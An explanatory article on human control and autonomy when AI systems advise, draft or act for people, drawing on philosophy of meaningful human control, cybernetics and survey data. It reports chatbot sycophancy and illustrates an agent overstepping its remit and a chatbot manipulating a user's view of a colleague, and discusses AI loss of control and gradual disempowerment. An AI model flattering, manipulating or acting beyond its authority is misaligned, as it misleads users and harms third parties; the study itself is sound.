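# Human control and autonomy when AI mediates action and decisions

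## How AI comes between people and their actions

AI mediation occurs when an artificial intelligence system stands between a person and the world and shapes what the person perceives, chooses or does. Much older technologies, such as maps and clocks, also mediate how people travel and work. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now take over parts of deliberation too. They give opinions on personal decisions and write letters, and they can complete tasks once someone connects them to a mailbox or a payment account.

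Writing on this subject addresses both whether people who use AI still control what happens and whether their decisions are still their own. Philosophers discuss the second question under the name of autonomy. Policy documents on AI often conflate the two. In *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, Prunkl (2023) points out that some guidelines equate protecting autonomy with preventing manipulation, and others with keeping human control over the technology. These aims call for different measures. For example, a ban on fraudulent political targeting does not help a passenger who cannot override a driverless car.

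### One message, answered with more and more help

Suppose Maya manages projects, and her colleague Tom writes to her, copying in their manager, to say that she left his work out of a presentation and that it wasn't the first time. Without AI, she would work out how far he is right, decide what she wants from the exchange, write a reply and send it.

Suppose first that the AI only advises. Maya describes the quarrel to a chatbot and asks what she should do, and it suggests that she call Tom before writing anything. She still does nearly all the work. She supplies the facts, weighs the suggestion, decides whether to call, and chooses every word. But the chatbot knows only her side, and if it tends to agree with its users, it may repeat her own view as though it were an independent opinion. Anthropic, which makes Claude, looked for this tendency in conversations from March and April 2026. It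 found excessive agreement or praise in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of all requests for personal guidance (*How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, 2026). A later model roughly halved the rate for relationships in the company's own tests.

Drafting goes further. Maya pastes in Tom's message, asks for a reply that is friendly but admits nothing, and gets three paragraphs within seconds. Her job is now to read, alter and approve them. The Cosmos Institute, which runs programmes and fellowships for people who build AI, describes this change in *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* as a move from originating an answer to selecting one. She can still reject the draft. But she might have written something shorter and clumsier that conceded more, and with a finished reply on the screen, she may never think of that version.

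How much people read and change what AI produces is partly known, at least for work. The research group Epoch AI surveyed 1,106 employed US adults in July 2026 about ten kinds of task. *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and substantially reworked or redid only 5%. Those figures cover data analysis and record-keeping as well as prose. Light editing may mean that the draft was good or that the reader didn't check it carefully.

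In the last version, the AI acts. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as e-mail or a web browser, with little supervision. The person it acts for is its principal. Before going on leave, Maya gives an agent access to her mailbox and calendar and tells it to deal with routine messages and keep relations friendly. When Tom's complaint arrives, the agent classes it as routine, apologises in her name and books half an hour with him for the following Monday. Maya chose the goal, granted the access and set whatever limits she thought of, and she may read the log when she returns. But she has not judged Tom's complaint, and she may not know that he made one.

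In an essay from the Cosmos Institute, a model that drafts a contract still leaves a person to deliberate over it, but a model that also sends the contract needs little human deliberation beyond oversight. The essay ranks technologies by how much judgement they leave to people, starting with those that leave the most. The first group strengthens a human ability, as an abacus helps with arithmetic. The second shapes the choices people face, for instance by putting one option first. The third simulates judgement by producing candidate answers, and the last replaces judgement by carrying decisions out. Most technologies do several of these at once. Even replacement seldom removes people altogether. An airline pilot using autopilot no longer makes each correction, but still knows how to fly and supervises the system.

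The boundaries between these categories are therefore blurry, and how a person uses the software matters as much as how it is designed. If Maya sends an AI-drafted reply without reading it, the AI has effectively acted for her. An agent that stops to show her every message before sending it is drafting again.

### Control, autonomy and some neighbouring terms

Agency, in the widest sense, is the capacity to act. Philosophers dispute whether it requires intentions, and the answer determines whether the program that booked Tom's meeting acted. Delegation means handing a task to someone or something else to carry out on one's behalf. It always transfers work, but it doesn't always transfer control, which is the power to make outcomes depend on one's goals or reasons. Maya has control over the reply to Tom to the extent that she could have made it different if she had wanted to.

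A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and it seems unfair to hold any human responsible. For example, the agent, trying to be helpful, might forward Tom's complaint to the whole team and embarrass him. Maya neither ordered this nor foresaw it, and the engineers who built the agent had never heard of Tom. One could object that Maya is still responsible, because anyone who gives a program full access to their mailbox should expect accidents.

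Autonomy is the hardest of these terms. Prunkl defines it as a person's effective capacity to act on beliefs, values and reasons that are her own, and draws two conditions from this definition. The first is authenticity, which means that the beliefs and values must not result from manipulation or other distorting influences. The second, which Prunkl calls "agency", is that the person can act on them. This requires meaningful options as well as the absence of force, and it is a narrower sense of "agency" than the one given above.

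A person can control an action without acting autonomously, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a chatbot has been telling Maya for weeks that Tom resents her success, and she has come to believe it on no other evidence. She asks it for a cold reply to Tom, corrects two sentences and sends it. She has complete control over the message, which says exactly what she wanted, but she lacks autonomy in this decision because the hostility behind it is not authentically hers. Suppose instead that she decides she is too angry to be fair and asks a mediator to settle the matter, promising to accept the result. She has no control over what the mediator decides, but she chose to give up that control for her own reasons, when she had other options. However, a person who controlled nothing important in her life could hardly live by her own values, because autonomy includes an effective capacity to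 act.

### Whether machine autonomy comes at the expense of human autonomy

Engineers also use "autonomy" to mean a machine's ability to carry out tasks without human intervention. In *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI*, Prunkl argues that the nature of human and machine autonomy does not imply a trade-off between them. The shared word can make it seem that people must lose autonomy as machines gain it. Prunkl cites a 1997 robotics paper that spoke of a "transfer" of autonomy from humans to systems, and a 2019 warning by the ethicists Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls that "growth in artificial autonomy may undermine the flourishing of human autonomy".

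System autonomy means independence from an operator and sometimes also the ability to learn from experience. It does not involve forming beliefs and values, which is what human autonomy consists in. The two also differ in worth, since many moral and political institutions rest on the autonomy of persons, while a machine's autonomy is at most useful for completing a task. If these are different properties, an increase in one is not by definition a decrease in the other.

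Prunkl then examines each condition of human autonomy separately. AI can damage authenticity, for example through manipulative content tailored to the individual, but it can also strengthen it by helping people think through a complicated choice or notice a bias. The effect depends on how people design and deploy the system, and can't be determined from the system's degree of independence alone. For example, the chatbot that talked Maya into a grudge only gave advice, while an agent working alone for a week might do exactly what she would have wanted.

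Prunkl illustrates the capacity to act on one's values with a non-AI example. Sarah is unusually busy, so she asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping and tells him to choose whatever he wants. She has not surrendered her autonomy, because nobody forced her to ask him and nobody forces her to eat what he buys. Delegation is compatible with autonomy as long as it is voluntary and based on informed consent, and Prunkl sees almost no difficulty in applying this to AI.

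Suppose Sarah had no time to shop and so had no real choice about asking. Prunkl replies that dependence alone cannot be the problem, because everybody depends on electricity and on other people, and hardly anyone would be autonomous if autonomy meant independence. The test is whether a dependence is legitimate and morally defensible. In *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, Cavalli separates the engineered autonomy of machines from human autonomy. Cavalli also rejects the ideal of a self free of outside influence, which the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis called a "philosophical fantasy". But Cavalli draws a more worried conclusion than Prunkl. If people's autonomy depends on their surroundings, it matters a great deal that automated systems increasingly design those surroundings, often without people noticing.

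Prunkl's argument succeeds in its modest aim of ruling out a trade-off by definition, but it leaves open the possibility of a trade-off in practice. Two different kinds of thing can still trade off, as when more traffic leaves a village with less quiet. Prunkl acknowledges this, allowing that the risks to people's capacity to act may become more pressing as AI spreads, and gives two cases in which autonomous systems do harm. Automated loan decisions can close off important options for applicants, and recommendation algorithms can keep people on a platform for longer than they would approve of on reflection.

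Sarah delegates her own shopping and eats the groceries herself, but when a bank delegates its lending decisions, the applicant lives with the result and may never have agreed to the arrangement. Similarly, Tom receives an apology from a program that only Maya authorised. Prunkl notes a related ambiguity in Floridi and Cowls's proposal that humans should stay free to decide which decisions to delegate. "Humans" could mean users, operators or citizens, and the demands on designers and regulators depend on which is meant.

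Informed consent is also harder to get. Sarah knows John and can guess what he will buy, but Maya can't predict nearly as well how an agent will interpret an instruction to keep relations friendly. Prunkl lists the unpredictability of some AI systems among the real sources of risk and distinguishes it from their operating without supervision. That distinction seems too sharp. A human reads an unpredictable adviser's output before anything happens, but there may be nobody checking an unpredictable agent, so operating without supervision makes the same fault more dangerous.

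Repeated delegation could do damage even if each act passes Prunkl's test. One shopping trip by John does Sarah no harm, but Prunkl's 2023 article lists loss of the competence to make decisions among the possible results of routinely outsourcing them. The Cosmos Institute shares this concern, arguing that people learn to deliberate by deliberating and living with the consequences, so someone may formally remain a decision-maker after losing the habits that role requires.

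### How common mediated action has become

AI already mediates many decisions, although most of the good figures come from the United States. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, report that 65% of US adults had used a language model in the week before their May 2026 survey. Anthropic classed roughly 6% of the Claude conversations it sampled as requests for guidance on what to do in the user's own life, and about a quarter of those concerned work and careers. Anthropic's figures describe only Claude, whose users are not a cross-section of the public.

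Drafting with AI is common at work. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 32% of US workers said they had used AI on the job to write communications, documentation or instructions. Fuller delegation is less common but no longer marginal. Among Epoch AI's respondents, 20% said that AI now handles all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor.

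The evidence is thinner for agents that act in everyday life. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) describes a June 2026 survey in which 8% of US adults said they used such agents and 40% said they would hand over at least one task. A public relations firm that sells AI-related services commissioned the survey, and the 40% includes anyone who ticked even one item on a list of tasks. No more than about one person in eight chose any single task, even booking a restaurant.

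These numbers don't measure how the help affects the people who use it. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 39% of language-model users said they were growing overly dependent on the models for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 22% said they had felt manipulated. Such self-reports are a poor guide to harm. They can overstate it, because a person can rely on a tool without losing anything, or understate it, because someone whom a system had manipulated skilfully would have no reason to report it.

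Three questions remain about Maya and Tom. What would Maya need to count as in control of the reply, or as having decided on it autonomously? Does a year of such assistance weaken those capacities, leave them intact, or even improve them? And if Tom takes comfort from an apology that Maya never read, was it her apology, made with a tool, or the agent's, or one they made together?

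## What a person needs to be in control

When Maya returns from leave, the agent has already apologised to Tom in her name. Two accounts of control offer different tests of whether this was under her control. One grew out of the philosophy of moral responsibility, and its test is whether the agent's behaviour depended on human reasons. The other draws on cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves through feedback, and its test is whether she can set goals and reliably reach them.

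### Control as responsiveness to reasons

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report, and by 2014 it was a central theme of UN talks, but no definition has yet been generally accepted (Liu and Xu, 2025, *Human-controllable AI*). In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) wanted a definition that engineers could design for. They pointed out that the presence of a human is little evidence of control, since someone whose only task is to press a button when a light comes on has neither the information nor the options to direct anything.

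They adapted their conditions from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who had asked when people are morally responsible for ordinary actions and answered that people need "guidance control". The process that leads to an action has to respond to reasons, so that in a wide enough range of circumstances, strong reasons to act differently would lead the person to do so. Agoraphobia can prevent this, as when a person sees someone in trouble on the street, accepts that she ought to help, and still can't leave the house. The process must also be the person's own, which excludes brainwashing. A process that relies on chance can still meet this condition, because someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has adopted that way of deciding and is responsible for the result.

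Fischer and Ravizza described what happens in one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machine as part of the process through which people act. In their version, responsiveness to reasons becomes *tracking* and ownership becomes *tracing*. They present both as necessary for control.

A system tracks a human reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. A good record is not enough to pass this test, because the test concerns cases that never came up. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs without error. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the classifier relied on the snow, so it would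 have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

Maya's agent could pass or fail in the same way. Perhaps Maya would also have apologised to Tom, so the agent did what she wanted. Even so, it tracked her reasons only if it would have withheld the apology had she thought Tom's complaint was dishonest. The agent also has to respond to the relevant facts, and it fails to do so if it mistakes a serious complaint for a routine message, whatever Maya wants.

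In classical engineering, control concerns the amount and quality of a controller's causal influence over a machine. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes a different idea of control, tracking, which depends on how far a system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons, whether or not anyone is operating it. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with temperature but not with humidity alone.

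Tracing concerns the people who design or use a system. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly when she crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink when she knew she would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this reasoning to cases with several people and a machine. They require at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justly blame that person for those effects.

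One person must have both kinds of understanding, but they are easily split between different people. In one of their military examples, the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Everyone acts reasonably given what they believe, but nobody satisfies the tracing condition. Maya and her agent's developers could be in the same position. The developers may know how often the agent misreads a complaint, but would be surprised to hear that they owe Tom anything. Maya knows that the message went out in her name, but not how the agent decides what is routine.

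Making someone formally responsible for a system does not give them control over it. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that designating the safety driver as responsible would not achieve tracing. The person also needs suitable training and a practical chance to act. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, warns that emergency workers who supervise drone swarms may similarly keep formal responsibility after losing the practical means to interrupt the system or object to what it is doing.

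Meaningful human control also does not guarantee good behaviour. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, and it does what she wants, the attack is a crime even though the weapon is under meaningful human control.

### A car that gets every manoeuvre right

People have reasons at several levels at once, and a machine can respond to some and miss others. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) orders reasons by their distance from the action. Proximal reasons are close to a single action, such as the intention to brake now, while distal reasons are the plans, values or norms behind a whole course of action, such as the plan to get home safely.

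*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses a self-driving car to show how the levels can diverge. Suppose the driver wants above all to arrive safely and doesn't mind being late. On an icy night, the navigation software picks the fastest route, an unlit road over a hill. The car slows at every bend, merges when it should and yields to a pedestrian. It tracks the driver's proximal reasons, because if she had wanted to brake earlier at any point, it would have done so.

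However, the car does not track her distal reason (her plan to get home safely), even if she arrives unharmed. It would have taken the same road if she had wanted to arrive quickly instead, so its choice of route does not depend on which of the two she wants. No improvement in braking or steering would correct this, because the fault lies in the choice of route.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that in such conflicts the car should respond to the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. In their example, Lucy takes the wheel because she feels like driving, and the car lets her. A few minutes later she fails to slow down for an obstruction, and the car takes back the steering because safety is the more distal reason.

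The rule works for Lucy, but it makes plans hard to override. Suppose she has told the car to get her home by six and then sees a cyclist lying in a ditch. Her wish to stop is proximal and conflicts with her plan, so the car, following the rule literally, would drive on. A defender could say that Lucy is also committed to helping people in danger, and that this commitment is more distal than her plan to be home by six. That seems right, but the car would then also need a ranking of her plans and values, which people rarely have worked out.

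### Control as setting and achieving goals

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that writers on the loss of control to AI seldom define what people would be losing. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to reliably achieve them. Under this definition, a person who wants the sun to rise doesn't control the sunrise, because it happens anyway. A lottery winner wasn't in control of winning, because buying tickets isn't a reliable way to win. The definition doesn't refer to a thing that the person controls, and they give the example of a farmer who has a splendid harvest but will still go hungry because he cannot cook.

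They divide control into four aspects. The first is the ability to set and change goals. A job seeker whose applications fail may apply elsewhere, or give up the larger goal of finding work and retire early. Someone who can pursue only the goals she started with has lost part of her control, however efficiently she pursues them. Goals form a hierarchy from broad ideals to concrete steps, and a person can keep a higher goal while replacing the steps below it.

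Achieving a goal takes a control loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, repeated as the situation changes. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on if the room is too cold. The decision-maker also needs a good enough model of its surroundings to judge what its interventions will do. While Maya is on leave, the agent runs a control loop over her mailbox many times a day. Her own loop over the agent runs only once, when she reads the log after the holiday, too late to stop the apology to Tom.

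A control loop can work perfectly and still have too few responses for the disturbances it faces. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby expressed this in 1956 as the law of requisite variety. Variety means the number of different states something can be in, and the law is that only variety in a system's responses can reduce the variety that disturbances cause in the outcomes. If there are *D* possible disturbances and *R* available responses, and any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance, then the number of different outcomes cannot fall below *D*/*R*, however the system chooses its responses.

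Suppose a room without heating would be anywhere from 0 to 8 degrees too cold, which gives nine possible disturbances in whole degrees. If the heater has three settings, it must use at least one of them for three or more of these disturbances, and those cases will end at three or more different temperatures. The heater therefore can't reduce the number of outcomes below three. Settings that add 1, 4 and 7 degrees reach this limit. With the right choice each time, the room ends up one degree too warm, exactly right or one degree too cold. Hitting the target every time would take nine settings. But if the people in the room are content with anything within two degrees of the target, there are five acceptable outcomes, and two settings are enough, for example 2 and 6 degrees.

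So a person can restore control by adding responses or by accepting a looser goal. Chin and colleagues add that only the variety a system will actually use counts. A heater that could run at nine levels but never goes above the third has three responses in practice. Responses must come in time too. A thermostat that took a reading once a year would be useless however powerful the heater was. The law also shows why a stop button gives so little control over an AI agent. The button offers two responses, "carry on" and "stop", while the agent may go wrong in hundreds of ways that each need a different correction.

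The last aspect is goal alignment. Two goals are aligned when actions that pursue one also help to achieve the other. A delivery company needs its drivers to want to arrive on time, but their unrelated goals, such as learning the guitar, don't need to align with the company's. Alignment often conflicts with variety. A driver with wide discretion can find a way round a closed road, but she can also use that discretion for her own purposes. Strict rules prevent this misuse but also stop her from taking another route. Maya faced the same choice when she set up the agent. She could have allowed it only to file messages, which would have been safe but not very useful.

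### Getting what one wants from a system one cannot steer

Suppose a driverless shuttle runs only between Maya's street and her office. It is safe and punctual, and she wants to go to the office every morning. By Chin and colleagues' definition, she is in control of getting to work because she sets an attainable goal, takes a step towards it and reliably succeeds. But the shuttle does not track her reasons, because it would still take her to the office if she wanted to visit her mother instead.

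Some of this disagreement disappears when different kinds of control are separated. Chin and colleagues distinguish control of a particular goal from being in control in general, which includes the freedom to set new goals. Maya has control of her goal of getting to the office, but the shuttle doesn't help her if she decides to go somewhere else. The shuttle may well track the reasons of the planners who laid out the route, in which case it is under meaningful human control, though not under hers.

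The accounts still differ on whether people need to control AI systems at all. Chin and colleagues hold that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling the machines involved, and their four aspects include nothing like tracing. If a town reliably gets clean water from a program that no living person understands, the town controls its water supply on their account, but the program is not under meaningful human control because nobody is in a position to answer for it. Conversely, a car that responds faithfully to its driver but can't climb a snowy hill may satisfy tracking and tracing, though its driver is not in control of reaching the top.

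Reliable results alone don't seem to give a person control over a task they delegate. The shuttle serves Maya only as long as the planners' goals happen to match hers, and the operator could change the route next month. The ability to steer matters most once the goals no longer match, and by then it may be too late to acquire it. But tracking alone is little use to a person whose perfectly responsive agent never gets anything done. Control over a delegated task seems to require both tracking and reliable results.

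### Whose reasons count, and how much they settle

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open whose reasons a system should track, as long as the reasons are human and relevant. A car can be under meaningful human control while it overrules its driver, if it responds to the relevant reasons of designers or legislators. This makes sense for traffic law, but it is less reassuring for a personal agent, which might respond very well to its maker's reasons and badly to those of the person it acts for.

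Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that a system must track normative reasons, the considerations that actually count in favour of an action, which can differ from the motivating reasons a person acts on. Kozlovski tests the proposal with two passengers. One tells her car to drive over a neighbour's flower bed in revenge, and it seems right for the car to refuse. The other is a gambling addict who wants to go to a casino and bet his child's college fund. That is also a terrible decision, but a car that refused to take him would be acting as his guardian. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' idea of a "moral operational design domain", an explicit boundary on where and how a system ought to operate, could separate the cases. It might forbid driving on lawns but leave the choice of destination to the passenger, though someone would still have to decide where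 to draw the boundary.

Veluwenkamp raises a further problem for using tracking to help determine who is responsible. Many versions of consequentialism treat reasons as agent-neutral, so a stranger's pain gives everyone the same reason to relieve it. The problem seems to be that a system tracking one person's normative reasons would then track everyone's, so tracking could not single anyone out. Veluwenkamp concludes that the framework is committed to agent-relative reasons, such as a parent's special reason to feed her own child, and is incompatible with theories that deny them. Baum and colleagues look for an answer in the principal's role, as part of a proposal to oversee agents by setting their terms in advance.

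Kozlovski's own objection is that even the right reasons, correctly weighed, often don't determine a single action. He calls this reasons underdetermination and borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career may be better, yet they are hardly equal in value. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would settle the choice, and for most people it wouldn't. Kozlovski argues that such cases are common and that none of the proposals for tracking can handle them. Restricting a system to normative reasons doesn't help, because those are often the reasons that fail to settle the choice. A scale that scores reasons by their proximity would always produce an answer, but only by inventing a unit of measurement. He imagines software that calculates the best response to a mutiny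 by soldiers with real grievances, and considers the idea absurd.

Underdetermination also affects tracing. Suppose a program recommends giving an organ to patient A when the grounds for choosing patient B are equally respectable. A doctor who follows the recommendation can cite A's age or general health, but she can't explain why those considerations prevailed over the ones that favoured B, and B's family is owed that explanation.

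The objection is stronger against the scoring schemes than against tracking itself. Tracking requires that behaviour would change if the relevant reasons changed, but not that those reasons always leave only one acceptable action. A good human assistant often has several acceptable ways to proceed. But Kozlovski has identified a problem that the counterfactual test misses. If Maya could reasonably either telephone Tom or write to him, an agent that always writes goes against none of her reasons but still makes a choice that was hers to make. He mentions several remedies for further study. The software could detect such cases and refer them to a human, though this would be tiresome if they are as common as he thinks. Designers could also make the criteria more precise, which would introduce some arbitrariness, or build on the philosopher Ruth Chang's view that people settle such choices by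 committing themselves to one option.

### Testing control at the steering wheel

Earlier researchers judged automated cars by analysing crashes and interviewing users. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* that crash analyses miss the interaction between driver and car as it happens, and that the interview questions were not designed to measure meaningful human control. They put 24 drivers in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. The car kept to 50 km/h along a two-way rural road. Participants had no pedals and had to steer past slower traffic without hitting oncoming vehicles.

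Each participant drove once with manual steering and eight times with automation, four times in each of two modes. Under haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel continuously, and the driver can feel how the automation is steering. Under traded control, only one of them steers at a time. When the driver pushed harder than a small threshold, the automation stopped steering, and it began to take over again once the driver had eased off for more than a second. In every automated run, the car at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as though it had failed to detect him, and would have hit him if the driver had not intervened.

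Drivers did better with shared control in the emergency. They reacted faster, by 1.33 standard deviations, had more time before a collision at their closest approach to the motorcyclist, and needed less peak force. The two modes did not differ detectably in how smoothly the car moved or how much the driver and automation pushed against each other.

After each automated run, the drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10, such as that they had sufficient control or that the car had understood their intentions. George and colleagues based five of the statements on Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' proposed conditions for meaningful human control, and added one on safety and one on trust. They predicted fifteen links between the ratings and the drivers' behaviour, and the data confirmed one. The more the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less drivers felt that the car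 understood them. Contrary to another prediction, drivers who reacted later tended to feel more in control. The researchers suggest that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may feel more like control than a small early one.

The confirmed link is a problem for measuring control with questionnaires, because the automation in this experiment followed a pre-recorded path and had no understanding of the driver. George and colleagues acknowledge this, and infer that careful tuning of the steering forces can make people feel understood. But tracking concerns what the car would do if the driver's reasons were different, and feeling understood is no evidence of that. A direct test would change the drivers' goals, say from arriving quickly to arriving safely, and record whether the car's behaviour changed with them. The study was also small, and its participants were students and researchers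 aged 23 to 36 at one Dutch university. George and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence for their method.

### Whether more control is always better

Most of this work assumes that control over AI is desirable. The philosopher Sven Nyholm questioned that assumption in 2022. As Chin and colleagues summarise his argument, control varies along several dimensions, such as direct or indirect and robust or fragile. Its value also depends on who or what is controlled. Self-control is usually good, but control over other people is often bad, and slavery is the extreme case. People therefore may have reason not to want some forms of control over AI systems. Vacek replied in 2023 that limited yet considerable control over AI is desirable.

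Nyholm's comparison is strongest if some AI systems can be wronged by being controlled, now or in the future. If Maya's agent is just an elaborate part of how she handles letters, her control over it looks more like self-control. If it has interests of its own, dominating it completely would need a justification that controlling a thermostat does not. Vacek's middle position seems workable in either case, since people commonly have considerable but limited control over others, as when an employer may decide what an employee works on but not how she spends her evenings.

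The argument matters for tracking, because tracking is a relation between people and a system they control, and it may or may not be right for people to control that system. Chin and colleagues' definition avoids the issue, because people can set and reach their goals without mastery over anyone.

### When groups lose control

Chin and colleagues treat companies, governments and even research communities as capable of control too, because these groups can set and pursue goals. A group's control differs from that of its members. A delivery company can reliably get parcels delivered by setting routes and paying bonuses, without deciding how each driver takes a corner.

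AI can weaken a group's control without taking any control for itself. Chin and colleagues mention courts flooded with AI-generated fake evidence and journals flooded with fake submissions. In Ashby's terms, the disturbances have multiplied while the number of judges and reviewers has stayed the same. As a result, a court may no longer be able to reach its goal of deciding cases on genuine evidence.

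In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues described a larger process of this kind, gradual disempowerment. In Chin and colleagues' summary, small advances in AI could together leave humanity "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Incentives could cause the economy, culture and states to each drift away from human preferences. For example, a government funded by taxes on wages has a financial reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. If machines produced most of its revenue, that reason would weaken, even if no official wished anyone harm. Disempowerment may be relative, when people's share of influence shrinks, or absolute, when they can do less than before.

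Each step toward gradual disempowerment can look like success to whoever takes it. A firm that replaces its staff with agents has achieved its goal, and the agents may track the managers' reasons perfectly. The loss appears only at the level of society, so it is difficult to detect with tests designed for one person and one machine. Kulveit and colleagues propose estimating human disempowerment directly, limiting AI's influence, and strengthening people's influence.

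Some writers reply that humanity never controlled its economies or states and so can't lose control of them. The social theorists Watson and Brezovec argue that outsiders can only disturb such systems, not command them. Chin and colleagues answer that people have control in the sense that matters, even if it is imperfect, when they observe a system and shape its conditions so that it reliably moves towards their goals. Elections and taxes give people this kind of control, though clumsily and with long delays. Past experience can't settle whether they would keep doing so in an economy that no longer needed most people's labour.

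## What makes a decision a person's own

A person could achieve all her goals and still have reason to complain if someone else had instilled them without her knowing. Philosophers of personal autonomy try to explain what makes goals and decisions a person's own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* distinguishes personal autonomy from moral autonomy, the capacity to give oneself the moral law, which is an idea usually traced to Kant.

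### The fox and the job website

Suppose Tom has coordinated projects for ten years and wants to leave his firm to work in a museum. He joins a job website with a recommender system, a program that selects items for each user from a larger catalogue. This one ranks vacancies by how likely Tom is to click on them. He clicks on job titles he recognises, so the site shows him more coordination jobs. Three museums near his home are recruiting the whole time, but the museum jobs sink to page nine, and Tom concludes that no museum would have him. By spring he is telling friends that museums are gloomy and pay badly, and he is delighted when a larger firm hires him to coordinate projects.

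Tom has formed an adaptive preference, meaning he has adjusted what he wants to the options he thinks he has. Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), illustrated this with the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox comes to this view through a mechanism that works "behind his back" rather than through reasoning. It adjusts his desires to his options and spares him the frustration of wanting what he can't have.

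Elster saw a problem here for utilitarians who hold that it is right to satisfy people's desires. If preferences adapted without limit, every policy would satisfy them, and the theory would give no reason to choose one policy over another. The people who run the job website face a smaller version of this problem, because they could raise satisfaction either by finding users the jobs they want or by changing which jobs users want. They could not tell from a customer survey which they had done.

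Unlike the fox in the fable, who saw the grapes, many users of recommenders never see what the system leaves out, so they can't decide that it is out of reach. Their tastes may drift simply because they get used to what they see. Prunkl counts adaptation to pre-selected options among the threats to authenticity, and suggests that automation bias, the tendency to favour a computer's suggestions, may reinforce this adaptation.

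But adapting is often sensible. Most children who want to be astronauts end up wanting something else, and few of them are worse off for it. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. So if there is something wrong with Tom's change of heart, a theory of autonomy has to explain how it differs from ordinary growing up.

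### What guidelines mean by human autonomy

One regulator inspecting this website to protect human autonomy might test whether the ranking had distorted Tom's wishes, while another might check whether he could turn the ranking off and search for museum jobs himself. The first would be checking authenticity, which Prunkl treats as the internal side of autonomy, and the second would be checking agency, the external side.

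The official documents divide in much the same way. The European Commission's expert group on AI wants no "unjustified coercion, deception, or manipulation", which mainly protects authenticity. Coercion seems to belong with agency, though, because someone who hands over his wallet at gunpoint knows what he would rather do. Floridi and Cowls want to protect "human decision-making power", and the OECD refers to a "capacity for human determination", both of which are closer to agency. The Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics leaves autonomy undefined.

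Prunkl adds that regulators must make decisions before they can protect either authenticity or agency. For authenticity, they must decide which influences on people are permissible. For agency, they must decide which options are essential and how to trade one freedom against another. Protecting one also doesn't guarantee that the other is protected. The website could give Tom a button that turns the ranking off, but if his taste has already changed, he won't press it.

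### Standing behind one's desires

Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin both located autonomy in a person's attitude to his own desires. A smoker may crave a cigarette (a first-order desire) and also want to be rid of the craving (a second-order desire). For Frankfurt, a person acts autonomously when he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him and identifies with it wholeheartedly. The reluctant smoker fails this test, but Tom passes because he wants the coordination job and is pleased to want it. Even Maya's grudge against Tom, which a chatbot fed for weeks, would be her own by this standard if she held it without misgivings.

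Dworkin defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on first-order desires and to accept them or try to change them. He also required that nothing subvert this reflection, as hypnosis or subliminal messages would. But he admitted that he had no general account of which influences subvert reflection and which improve it, as Colburn (2011) points out in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*. We therefore can't use his theory to judge Tom's case without first deciding whether a ranking algorithm subverts reflection.

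Second-order desires can also result from manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) links this difficulty to an infinite regress. If a second-order desire needs a third-order desire to establish its authenticity, the third needs a fourth, and so on. In Marilyn Friedman's example, a woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wants to be rid of such disobedient wishes. This second-order desire seems less authentic than her desire not to wash the dishes.

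Frankfurt later tried to stop the regress by appealing to satisfaction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* explains as an absence of restlessness or resistance towards one's motives. A satisfied person needs no further desire to approve the ones she has. However, successful adaptation produces this satisfaction, so the more thoroughly Tom convinces himself that museums are gloomy, the more clearly he passes Frankfurt's revised test.

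### How the desire came about

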